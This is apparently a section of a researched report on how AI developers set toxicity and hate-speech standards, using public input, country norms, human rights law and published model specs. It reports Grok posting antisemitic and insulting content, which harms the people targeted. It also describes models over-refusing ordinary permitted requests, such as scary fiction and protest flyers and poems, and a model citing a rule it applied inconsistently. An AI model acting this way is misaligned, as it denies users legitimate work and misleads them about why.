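### Choosing a panel

A company can also give minorities more influence, without giving them a veto, by choosing who sits on a panel. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this with simulated jurors. The researchers started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They then trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

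The user assigns characteristics such as race, gender and politics to 12 jury seats. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's result. It also shows how often the juries would disagree and the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict.

The jury's makeup can depend on the text. In one scenario, a news site reserves four of the 12 seats for whichever group an article is about, so women get extra seats for an article on women's rights. This resembles weighting for the targeted group, but the other eight jurors' judgements still count.

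Predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual rating histories had an average error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that demographics alone are weak predictors of a person's judgement.

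Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could use 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments.

That 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The 16 moderators chose the juries, and another 16 might have allocated the seats differently. The jurors never saw the new comments. The system can only seat people like those in the original data, so a company with no Indonesian raters can't get an Indonesian jury. The main advantage of choosing a jury explicitly is openness. A company that uses a pooled majority also has a jury, but nobody chose its members deliberately, and outsiders usually can't see who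 they are.

### Asking the public to write the rules

All these methods judge one text at a time. A model also has to handle texts that nobody has rated, so a company might ask people which rules the model should follow.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked the public to write principles for training a language model. The experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), built on Anthropic's existing training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model compares possible responses using a list of written principles (the "constitution"), and the developer trains the model towards the better ones. Anthropic's staff had previously chosen the principles for its Claude models.

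The participants were 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and were chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on proposed rules and could add their own, casting 38,252 votes in total. The researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and statements they considered hateful or offensive, which left 275 statements. The researchers therefore made some decisions about toxicity before the public could vote on the rules.

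They then used the pattern of votes to divide participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, the score when 85% of each of the two groups agrees. A statement that everyone in one group but only half of the other agrees with scores 0.5 and fails. This is a softer version of the any-group method, except that objections remove a rule instead of blocking a text. The same threshold also gets stricter with more groups, since 85% agreement in each of four groups would score only 0.52.

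The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a group that votes differently enough to form its own cluster. But if 5% of participants, spread evenly across the two clusters, rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 and pass easily. A small religious or disabled minority could be in that position.

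Participants agreed about most things. They were divided over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, so neither principle became a rule. A proposal to keep "diversity, equity, and inclusion" out of the AI's training failed because too few people supported it overall.

The public's rules on toxicity included choosing the response that is "least toxic" and the one that "least promotes hate speech or harmful ideologies". People can easily agree on such rules because the rules don't define what counts as toxic or harmful. Two people who want the least toxic response can still disagree about whether a joke about a doctrine is toxic, and under this method the answer depends on the language model.

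The rules also reflected who took part. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but no such principle appears in the public version. The participants were American, so their choices can't show what people elsewhere would have chosen, and Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with other communities.

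The team trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, and the two were about equally good at language and maths tasks. People who compared them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Both models were experimental, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well either followed its constitution.

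A popular rule can go wrong. The public constitution included a rule to choose the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. The people who voted for the rule may have been thinking of threatening AI rather than scary fiction.

### Asking about examples instead

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided this problem by asking people about particular responses. The study included about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible responses to each, and said why.

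OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and reviewed the drafts internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, a summary of the announcement, the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica.

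The survey gave the public little power over toxicity rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, including the ban on hateful content. It also focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It has since released data from the study and describes the data as a tool for studying such disagreements rather than a source of correct answers.

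In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. That is fine if the company is open about it, but Coyne worries that a company might present its rules as the public's choice, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it made itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its largely automated process may not seem legitimate enough, and that it never asked participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant.

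Another weakness of asking about examples is that people can only choose between the responses they see. If a user requests a joke about a religion and all four responses politely decline, the rankings show which refusal people like best, but not whether they wanted the joke. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that this is a general problem, because language models tend to give similar responses that hide the main differences in people's values. The remedy is to deliberately generate responses that differ. OpenAI did something similar by having three of its four responses reflect different opinions about the best answer.

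The researchers used their approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made in several languages by people in five countries. They found that more varied responses made it much easier for training methods to learn that people want different things. The dataset is far larger than OpenAI's survey, but it is data for developers to use and did not come with changes to any company's rules. A developer that trains one model on it still has to decide what to do when people in the five countries prefer different responses.

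## Should one standard apply in every country?

One standard can reasonably cover attacks on groups in every country. It fits ordinary rudeness less well, and it should not include laws that shield rulers from criticism. A developer's main options are to use the same rules everywhere, base its rules on international human rights law, follow each country's norms and laws, or let deployers and users decide. The best option depends a lot on the output, because insults to a minority, a president and a religion raise different problems even when they are equally crude.

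### Grok's two failures in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly posted several antisemitic comments on the social network X, including some that praised Adolf Hitler (AP, 2025). xAI removed posts and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

In the same week, Grok answered some questions in Turkish by insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. A Turkish court then blocked some of Grok's content, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The authorities cited laws that make such insults, including insults to religious values, punishable by up to four years in prison. The case concerned about 50 posts, so the order was narrower than the "ban on Grok" that some outlets described. A second order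 in September covered Grok's whole X account, but nobody had enforced it when Nazli (2025) reported on it in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*.

The antisemitic posts attacked people for their religion or ethnicity, so they fit the UN's definition of hate speech. Insults to a president don't, because that definition excludes public officials. But according to a pro-government Turkish channel cited by AP, Grok had posted vulgarities about Erdoğan and his late mother, which would be toxic under most definitions.

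xAI could therefore stop Grok from writing such vulgarities without accepting that presidents deserve special protection. One way to tell the two motives apart is to change the target. If Grok would write the same thing about the mother of Norway's prime minister, then refusing to write it about Erdoğan's mother enforces Turkish law rather than a rule about insults.

### The same rules everywhere

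Evidence about what people find toxic gives some support to a single worldwide standard, because individuals within a country differ far more than countries do. A developer that wrote 50 national policies would have to translate, test and update them all, and most of the disagreement would remain. A single standard also protects people equally, so a rule against demeaning gay people would help a user in Riyadh as much as one in Rotterdam. And texts cross borders, so people may read a leaflet in a different country from the one where a user requested it.

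The main objection to a single standard is that somebody has to choose it, so a supposedly universal rule may be one region's rule applied everywhere. *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI* (Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that chatbots mostly reflect American values, or those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

A uniform policy can also fail because its writers lack local knowledge. They may agree with Filipinos that insulting an indigenous minority is wrong but not recognise the insult. This problem is easier to fix because it requires better information rather than a different rule.

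In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could learn to avoid both widely recognised and culturally specific harms. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts that invited harmful answers. The writers labelled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if recognising it took cultural or historical knowledge. In one local prompt, the writer asked in Filipino why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of all the prompts were local, from 19% of those in Arabic to 49% of those in Filipino.

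The researchers then trained a small model, Aya 23 8B, in six of the languages. They started with 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a larger model write variations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. Aya first learned to imitate the better answers, and then to favour them over the worse ones. These safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest came from ordinary requests. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers harmful. (The first row is worked out from the reported reductions.)

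| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to global prompts | Harmful answers to local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 36% | About 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on examples of either local or global harms reduced both. Surprisingly, local examples alone worked best, even for global harms, though this result comes from one small model and may not generalise. After the first stage of training, before the model learned to favour one answer over another, the three versions were within two percentage points of each other.

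GPT-4 also rated fewer answers harmful than native speakers did. In a sample of the fully trained model's answers, native speakers found 30.5% harmful, while GPT-4's figure was 14.4%. By the native speakers' ratings, the share of harmful answers still fell by almost half, from 56.7%. But in French, harmful answers became more common for local prompts even though they became less common overall, and the researchers could not explain why.

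The experiment suggests that a worldwide standard can take in local knowledge without getting worse at preventing familiar harms. The harms went well beyond toxicity and included suicide. The experiment is weaker evidence about real conflicts of values, because all the training aimed to reduce harm. Nobody tried to make the model treat a wedding toast for two grooms as harmless in one country and offensive in another. To do that, a model would need to know who will read the toast and what people in that reader's country think. When Saakyan and colleagues asked newer models to judge texts as members of different cultural groups, the models were unreliable.

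### Human rights law as the standard

A developer can borrow universal values that governments have already agreed on rather than invent its own. The main source is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined.

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of borders. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when the restriction is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

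For a toxicity policy, the two articles set limits in both directions. Article 20 identifies hatred that a model should not produce. Article 19 is a reason not to treat criticism of a government as if it were hatred. The UN committee that interprets the Covenant considers laws that penalise such criticism incompatible with it, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains. (The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts.)

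This approach has two advantages over rules a company makes up. It protects minorities whom a local majority dislikes, and it gives a company a public reason to resist a government's demands. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which aren't legally binding, companies should respect human rights themselves. When local law conflicts with those rights, they should look for ways to honour them as far as they can.

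Deciding when hatred is serious enough to prohibit is harder. In 2012, experts brought together by the UN's human rights office produced the Rabat Plan of Action, which includes a six-part test for when a state should treat speech as criminal incitement. The table explains each part of the test and how well it fits a model's output.

| Factor | What a court considers | How it fits a model's output |
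|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Poorly, if the model doesn't know where the text will appear |
| Speaker | The speaker's status and influence over the audience | Awkwardly, since a model holds no office but may have millions of users |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite (carelessness isn't enough) | Badly, unless the court looks to the user or the company instead |
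| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech was | Well, because the text itself supplies most of the evidence |
| Extent | How public the speech was and how many people it reached | Well for Grok's public posts, less well for a private chat that a user may later publish |
| Likelihood | The chance that the speech would lead to harm, and how soon | Poorly, because one request reveals little about what follows |

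Intent is the hardest part of the test to apply. xAI presumably didn't mean for Grok to praise Hitler, so the posts might not count as incitement under a strict reading. But a company still has good reason to prevent hateful text it didn't intend. The user's intent is more relevant when someone asks for a propaganda leaflet, although the user can lie about it.

The test fits badly partly because it is meant for deciding whom a state may punish. A company that declines to write an insult doesn't fine or imprison anyone, and the user can still write the insult without help. A company can therefore refuse to write much more than a state can ban. The Rabat Plan recognises a class of speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility, and most toxic outputs probably fall into that class. The Covenant is little help in deciding whether a model may call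 an essay "lazy drivel" or roast a balding professor, so a company that adopts it still has to write most of its own policy.

A company's refusals can still affect free expression. The Oversight Board points out that many products may use the same model, so a restriction in the model can affect all of them. This is a good reason to be more careful about refusing political speech than about refusing personal insults.

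A second objection is that some countries haven't fully accepted the Covenant. China signed it but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia never joined. The United States ratified it but rejected any duty under Article 20 that would conflict with its own protection of free speech. Critics also call human rights a Western idea. Vicsek and colleagues reply by citing the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that human rights grew out of modern social, economic and political changes rather than anything uniquely Western. They add that Western governments' misuse of human rights language doesn't discredit the rights. Their reply seems right, but it is a moral argument for the standard and doesn't show that people everywhere accept it.

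### Following each country's norms

One argument for adapting the standard to each country is that local people know which words are hurtful and have to live with the results. Another is that a company in California has no obvious right to overrule another country's elected parliament. If it ignores local law, the government may block the service for everyone in the country. Adapting is also good for business, since people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. In May 2025, OpenAI announced plans for versions of ChatGPT adapted to each country's language and culture while still following some global standards.

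A country's norms are usually those of its majority or its government, so a model that follows them may give the least support to the people who are worst treated there.

In February 2024, Vicsek and colleagues looked for this effect by giving ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard eight homophobic statements, such as the view that being gay is immoral. Each statement had five versions. One gave no background, and the others said that the user lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, was an Orthodox Christian or was a conservative Muslim. They ran each version ten times on each chatbot, for a total of 800 answers.

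The researchers measured the share of words in the answers that openly supported gay people or LGBTQ+ people in general, and the share that did so by appealing to human rights, dignity or the harm of discrimination.

| Background given | ChatGPT: open support | ChatGPT: rights-based support | Bard: open support | Bard: rights-based support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 4.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
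| Lives in Russia | 11.0% | 6.0% | 53.8% | 23.5% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9.3% | 4.6% | 52.9% | 23.7% |
| Orthodox Christian | 7.8% | 2.5% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Conservative Muslim | 7.5% | 3.0% | 28.4% | 4.6% |

Religion had a larger effect than country. The share of supportive text in Bard's answers barely changed when the user mentioned Russia or Saudi Arabia, but it fell by about half when the user mentioned a faith. ChatGPT became less supportive in every case. Text urging respect for different cultural views rose from 13% of ChatGPT's words when the user gave no background to 24% for conservative Muslim users. Such text never exceeded about 1% of Bard's answers.

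The percentages exaggerate some of the changes, because Bard wrote longer answers when it had more background. For Orthodox Christians, the share of supportive words fell by half, but multiplying the shares by the total word counts shows that Bard wrote only about 13% fewer of them. It mostly added an explanation of Orthodox views. By the same calculation, Bard wrote about a third fewer supportive words for conservative Muslims and about 70% more for users in Russia.

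ChatGPT also applied its own rules unevenly. It attached a warning about a possible policy violation to every answer when the user gave no background. Judging by the word counts, the warning appeared less than half as often when the user claimed to be an Orthodox Christian, even though the statements about gay people were the same.

Neither system turned hostile, and text that openly endorsed anti-gay opinions never made up more than 2% of the words. Both systems are long obsolete, the tests were all in English, and the researchers connected through the United States. They couldn't tell whether the companies had planned the differences or the training data had caused them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adaptation can weaken support for a minority than of how today's chatbots behave.

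Some adaptation is clearly useful, and adapting to facts about a place is much easier to defend than adopting its prejudices. Vicsek and colleagues mention research that found chatbots giving queer users advice that could be dangerous in conservative societies. A gay man in Riyadh who wants to come out to his colleagues needs to hear about the legal risk. A model can warn him without suggesting the law is right, and it can explain Orthodox teaching to a believer without agreeing that gay people deserve fewer rights.

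### Laws that pull in different directions

A company can debate which norms to follow, but it can be penalized for breaking a law. Laws against insulting the powerful are very common. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO finding that defamation is a crime in 160 countries. Some countries specifically protect monarchs (lèse-majesté) or public authorities. Many no longer enforce these laws, but Turkey and Thailand do.

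European hate speech laws mostly protect groups rather than rulers. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It also covers denying or grossly trivialising genocide when this is likely to incite violence or hatred. Sexual orientation isn't on the EU's list, though many member states have added it to their own laws. The decision concerns public speech, so it applies much more clearly to Grok's posts on X than to an answer that only one user sees.

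China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, which most toxicity policies would also exclude. But they also ban content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, and require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company can't comply just by making its model polite.

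The United States has proposed a quite different approach. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would apply an existing ban on deceptive business practices to AI companies. A company could break the law by steering its model's outputs towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, that users wouldn't expect. The FTC says this applies even if the company is trying to obey a state law, such as Colorado's AI act. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal treats errors caused by technical limits more leniently, and that a company could reduce its risk with a prominent disclosure, but not with one buried in its terms of service.

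The proposal is not final. Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the official record still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. The law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that being only a proposal further reduces its force. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), nine civil rights groups ask the agency to withdraw it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that turning a raw language model into a useful product requires value judgements, so there is no neutral model for a company to distort.

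EFF is right about training, but the proposal may still leave room for toxicity policies. Most users presumably expect a chatbot not to insult them, so a rule against insults would hardly deceive anyone. The proposal would more naturally apply to a hidden rule that softened criticism of a foreign government.

If a company tried to satisfy every law by applying the strictest one everywhere, its model would refuse to mock any ruler or religion. Any government could then veto a text for users in every country, which is the same problem as letting any group veto one. This strategy also wouldn't guarantee compliance, because a model that upheld official Chinese values for American users without telling them could plausibly count as deception under the FTC's proposal.

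### When one country's limits reach users elsewhere

In a study published in July 2026, the Oversight Board examined whether models already treat rulers differently depending on local law. It tested ten models from six companies in March. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

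For each place, the Board made seven kinds of request about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Two asked for political criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether there were good reasons to protest against the target. The last two asked for a justification of violence against the target and a violent satire. The Board made each request five times, in English and from Australia, and got 13,524 usable responses. Human reviewers and automated classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and completed requests, and the classifiers agreed with people 97% of the time on a separate test sample.

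The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive places. There was no such gap for the other requests. The models refused to give opinions 41% of the time for both groups of places, and they refused nearly all the violent requests regardless of place. The table shows refusals of flyers and poems by model.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
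|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The overall averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, averaged refusal rates of roughly 45% for requests about permissive places and 65% for requests about restrictive ones. Three of the ten models showed essentially no difference, so the gap is avoidable.

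Some refusals cited rules that the model didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 declined most requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, citing a rule against such material about any political figure in any country. Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand, citing Thai lèse-majesté law, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

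Local law explains only part of the pattern. Turkey punishes insults to its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan that the Board requested. Taiwan strongly protects speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Models may be reacting to topics treated as sensitive in their training data or safety training, which the law only partly influences. The Board says it can't determine whether the cause is training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture.

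The study has other limits. For each model, the flyer and poem results for the five restrictive places come from only 40 different prompts, each repeated five times. The Board picked clear examples of each kind of place, so the results may not apply to countries in between. It tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so ordinary chatbot users may see different responses. Companies have since released newer models. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

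Concern for the user's safety may explain some of the refusals. A protest flyer about the Thai king could put its author in prison, and a model may have no evidence that the user is in Australia. In the opinion requests, 57% of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in the restrictive places mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such responses for the permissive places. But a model can write the flyer and add a warning. Refusing takes the decision away from the user, who may understand the danger better.

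Criticism of a ruler usually isn't toxic, but a broad rule against demeaning people could easily cover a satirical poem about a king, so these results matter for toxicity policies. The Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to government demands and tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer. The Board and the FTC agree on disclosure, though their concerns are very different.

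When social media companies comply with a country's restrictive law, they sometimes block a post only in that country. An AI developer could do something similar by putting a local rule in a filter or in instructions for users there. Training the rule into the model is riskier, because the same model may also serve people in other countries.

### Letting deployers and users choose

The fourth position is to have no national standards. If people in the same country disagree more than countries do, it makes sense to let individuals decide what they want to read. One user might enjoy crude satire and another might want no swearing. A deployer can also judge its audience better than a developer can, whether it runs a comedy app or a school tutoring service.

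The main objection to letting users choose is that their choices may hurt other people. Choice therefore works well for roasts and other insults that stay between a model and a willing adult, but badly for taunts or propaganda about others.

Even giving users full control wouldn't settle what a company should permit. The Oversight Board notes that xAI aims to "maximize" user control. xAI's Grok 4 Fast, one of the two models that never refused a flyer or poem, wrote violent satire about political targets in 35% of the cases where the Board requested it, more often than any other model. Some of that satire may be harmless, but a user's request doesn't show that it is.

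Deployers can easily make a model stricter by adding a filter, but the Board warns that restrictions built into the underlying model may be much harder to override. For example, a newspaper that wants satire about the Thai king can't get it from a model trained to refuse such requests. A developer that wants to leave this decision to others has to train a model that can follow either choice.

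## What do AI developers' published rules say?

Most large AI developers publish some rule against hateful output. They differ more on how to treat ordinary insults, who can change the rules, and how much to leave to the model's judgement.

AI developers publish usage policies, which set out what people may do with a model, and model specifications, which describe how the model should behave. If a user asks for a roast, a usage policy against insulting people prohibits the request, but it doesn't settle whether the model should refuse, tone down the jokes or comply. OpenAI and Anthropic publish both kinds of document, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). There is little independent guidance on writing a specification (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging International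 Best Practices for AI Model Specs*), which may be one reason the documents look so different.

### Six developers compared

The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 with the rules of five other developers. Anthropic's rules are in its constitution for the Claude models and a separate usage policy. The table also covers Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024, Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models, and xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy. DeepSeek's row describes China's interim rules on generative AI because the company has to follow them when it serves the public in China.

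| Developer | What the rules ban | Groups they name | Contexts they exempt | What deployers and users can change | Local law or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hateful content about protected groups; gratuitous abuse, by default | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." | Critical, analytical or educational use; work on the user's own text | The abuse rule, but not the hate rule | Openness about significant changes due to local law |
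| Anthropic | Hateful or discriminatory use | Race, religion, sexual orientation and others, with a catch-all | The model weighs the context | Swearing and harsh feedback, among other defaults | Conduct that people with very different values could accept |
| Google | Hate speech, harassment, insulting others | None | Education, documentary, science, art, large public benefit | Deployers can adjust filters for hate speech and harassment | Users must obey the law |
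| Meta | Harassment, abuse and bullying; discrimination in jobs, housing and credit | None | None | Deployers can retrain the model | Users must obey the law |
| xAI | Illegal use and serious harm to people | None | None | Users have wide freedom | Users must obey the law |
| DeepSeek | Ethnic hatred, discrimination, subversion of state power | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health | Services not open to the public in mainland China | Nothing the law requires | National law sets the rules |

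The lists of groups reflect where they were written. China's list includes region and occupation, so it could cover jokes about people from a particular province. OpenAI's list does not mention region. Caste is not on any of the lists, although the open-ended ones could cover it.

A short policy is a poor guide to what a model will do. Read literally, Google's ban on insulting others covers a satirical poem about a president, although the exception for art might allow it. In the Oversight Board's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and satirical poem, but Gemini 3 Pro refused some of them.

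Companies also have rules they don't publish. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set standards for the company's chatbots. It allowed them to demean people for a protected characteristic, and one example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The document doesn't strictly contradict Meta's public policy in the table, which covers people who use Llama, but readers couldn't have inferred the internal standard from that policy.

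One line in Grok's instructions seems to have mattered more than xAI's usage policy. After Grok made antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI partly blamed the line, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is much more detailed. It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and the level determines who can change it.

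| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore |
| Developer (here, the deployer) | Deployers | A tutoring service's ban on swearing |
| User | Users and deployers, if they say so explicitly | No gratuitous abuse of individuals |
| Guideline | Users and deployers, even by implication | No swearing, unless the context calls for it |

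OpenAI's rules allow the model to insult people only when the user asks for it. The model should mock a balding professor who asks to be roasted, but if a user only complains that a colleague types slowly, OpenAI marks a sarcastic remark about the colleague as a violation. Users don't have to ask for swearing explicitly, since a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough.

OpenAI's root rule forbids insults about a protected characteristic, whatever the user requests. That is easier to defend for the user who wanted taunts for a gay schoolmate than for a disabled comedian who wants jokes about her own disability, or a gay writer who wants a reclaimed slur in a friendly conversation between two characters. On a strict reading, the rule forbids these last two requests as well, because it covers slurs and demeaning language and has no exception for members of the group. OpenAI may have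 judged that the model can't check who is asking, but the distinction between in-group and outside speakers mattered a great deal to the raters in Chance and colleagues' study.

In the two flat-share adverts, OpenAI treats turning away white people as discrimination but turning away parents as an ordinary preference. American housing law, by contrast, protects both racial groups and families with children, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the law doesn't apply to choosing a flatmate. Someone who considers family status as important as race could reasonably object to OpenAI's answer.

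OpenAI also separates attacks on a group from criticism of a practice. If a user asks for all the reasons for putting Christians into camps, the model should decline and offer to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. If a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, the model should write it, and refusing is a violation. The approved paragraph cites medical bodies and includes a disclaimer that it isn't condemning any religion or group. OpenAI's approach resembles the UN's distinction between believers and tenets of faith. It also fits the principle in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

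Some religious readers would still find the paragraph insulting, but OpenAI has decided that their objection isn't a reason to refuse. A policy that lets any group veto a text is meant to avoid such decisions. OpenAI's decision seems right, because the paragraph demeans nobody and its main claims are about medical evidence.

### The exceptions

A disclaimer alone doesn't qualify an answer for the exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts. The same is true under OpenAI's separate rule on violent extremism. If a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, the model violates the rule by supplying it, even if it condemns the group first. The model can explain how such pamphlets create a sense of "us versus them", because that doesn't require writing one.

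OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore allows them in "artistic" contexts, but its rule on hateful content does not mention art. The rules therefore allow a novelist's gory scene more clearly than a bigot's dialogue, although the dialogue may be just as important to the book.

The exception for a user's own text also covers paraphrasing, formatting and correcting grammar. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so changing its form adds little risk, and that other tools can do much of this work. The model may use only what the user has supplied, so it may not fetch a banned text from a link or fill in missing parts.

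This reasoning works well for a moderator who needs to understand a threat in another language, but less well for someone who pastes in a clumsy racist leaflet and asks for better grammar and four translations. Although the leaflet already exists, the new versions could reach and persuade more people. The exception doesn't depend on the user's purpose, so as written it allows both requests. OpenAI says it may block requests or monitor for misuse outside the model, where it can look at more than one conversation. That is probably the better place to catch the leaflet writer, because a rule strict enough to stop him would also stop many moderators.

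### What OpenAI promises about local law

OpenAI makes two promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It will be open about significant changes to the model's behaviour, including changes due to local law, especially if they could affect people's fundamental rights. It also won't let localisation override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI could therefore let ChatGPT swear more freely in Australia than in Japan, but it could not lift the ban on hateful content in a country because most people there approve of it.

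The legal exception could be very wide. If a country bans insults to its king, OpenAI can restrict ChatGPT there without breaking its promise, as long as it discloses the change. OpenAI encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

The promise also doesn't clearly entitle users to a notice when a law changes an answer, as the Oversight Board recommends. Another rule in the Model Spec comes closer to requiring one. The model should not quietly follow an instruction from OpenAI or a deployer if doing so would mislead the user. For example, if a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. By the same reasoning, a model instructed not to mock a king should tell a user who asks for such a satire that it can't write one, rather than present a bland poem as its best effort.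 But the rule exempts instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so a deployer might be able to hide a political restriction by marking it that way.

### The October 2026 revision

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, so OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

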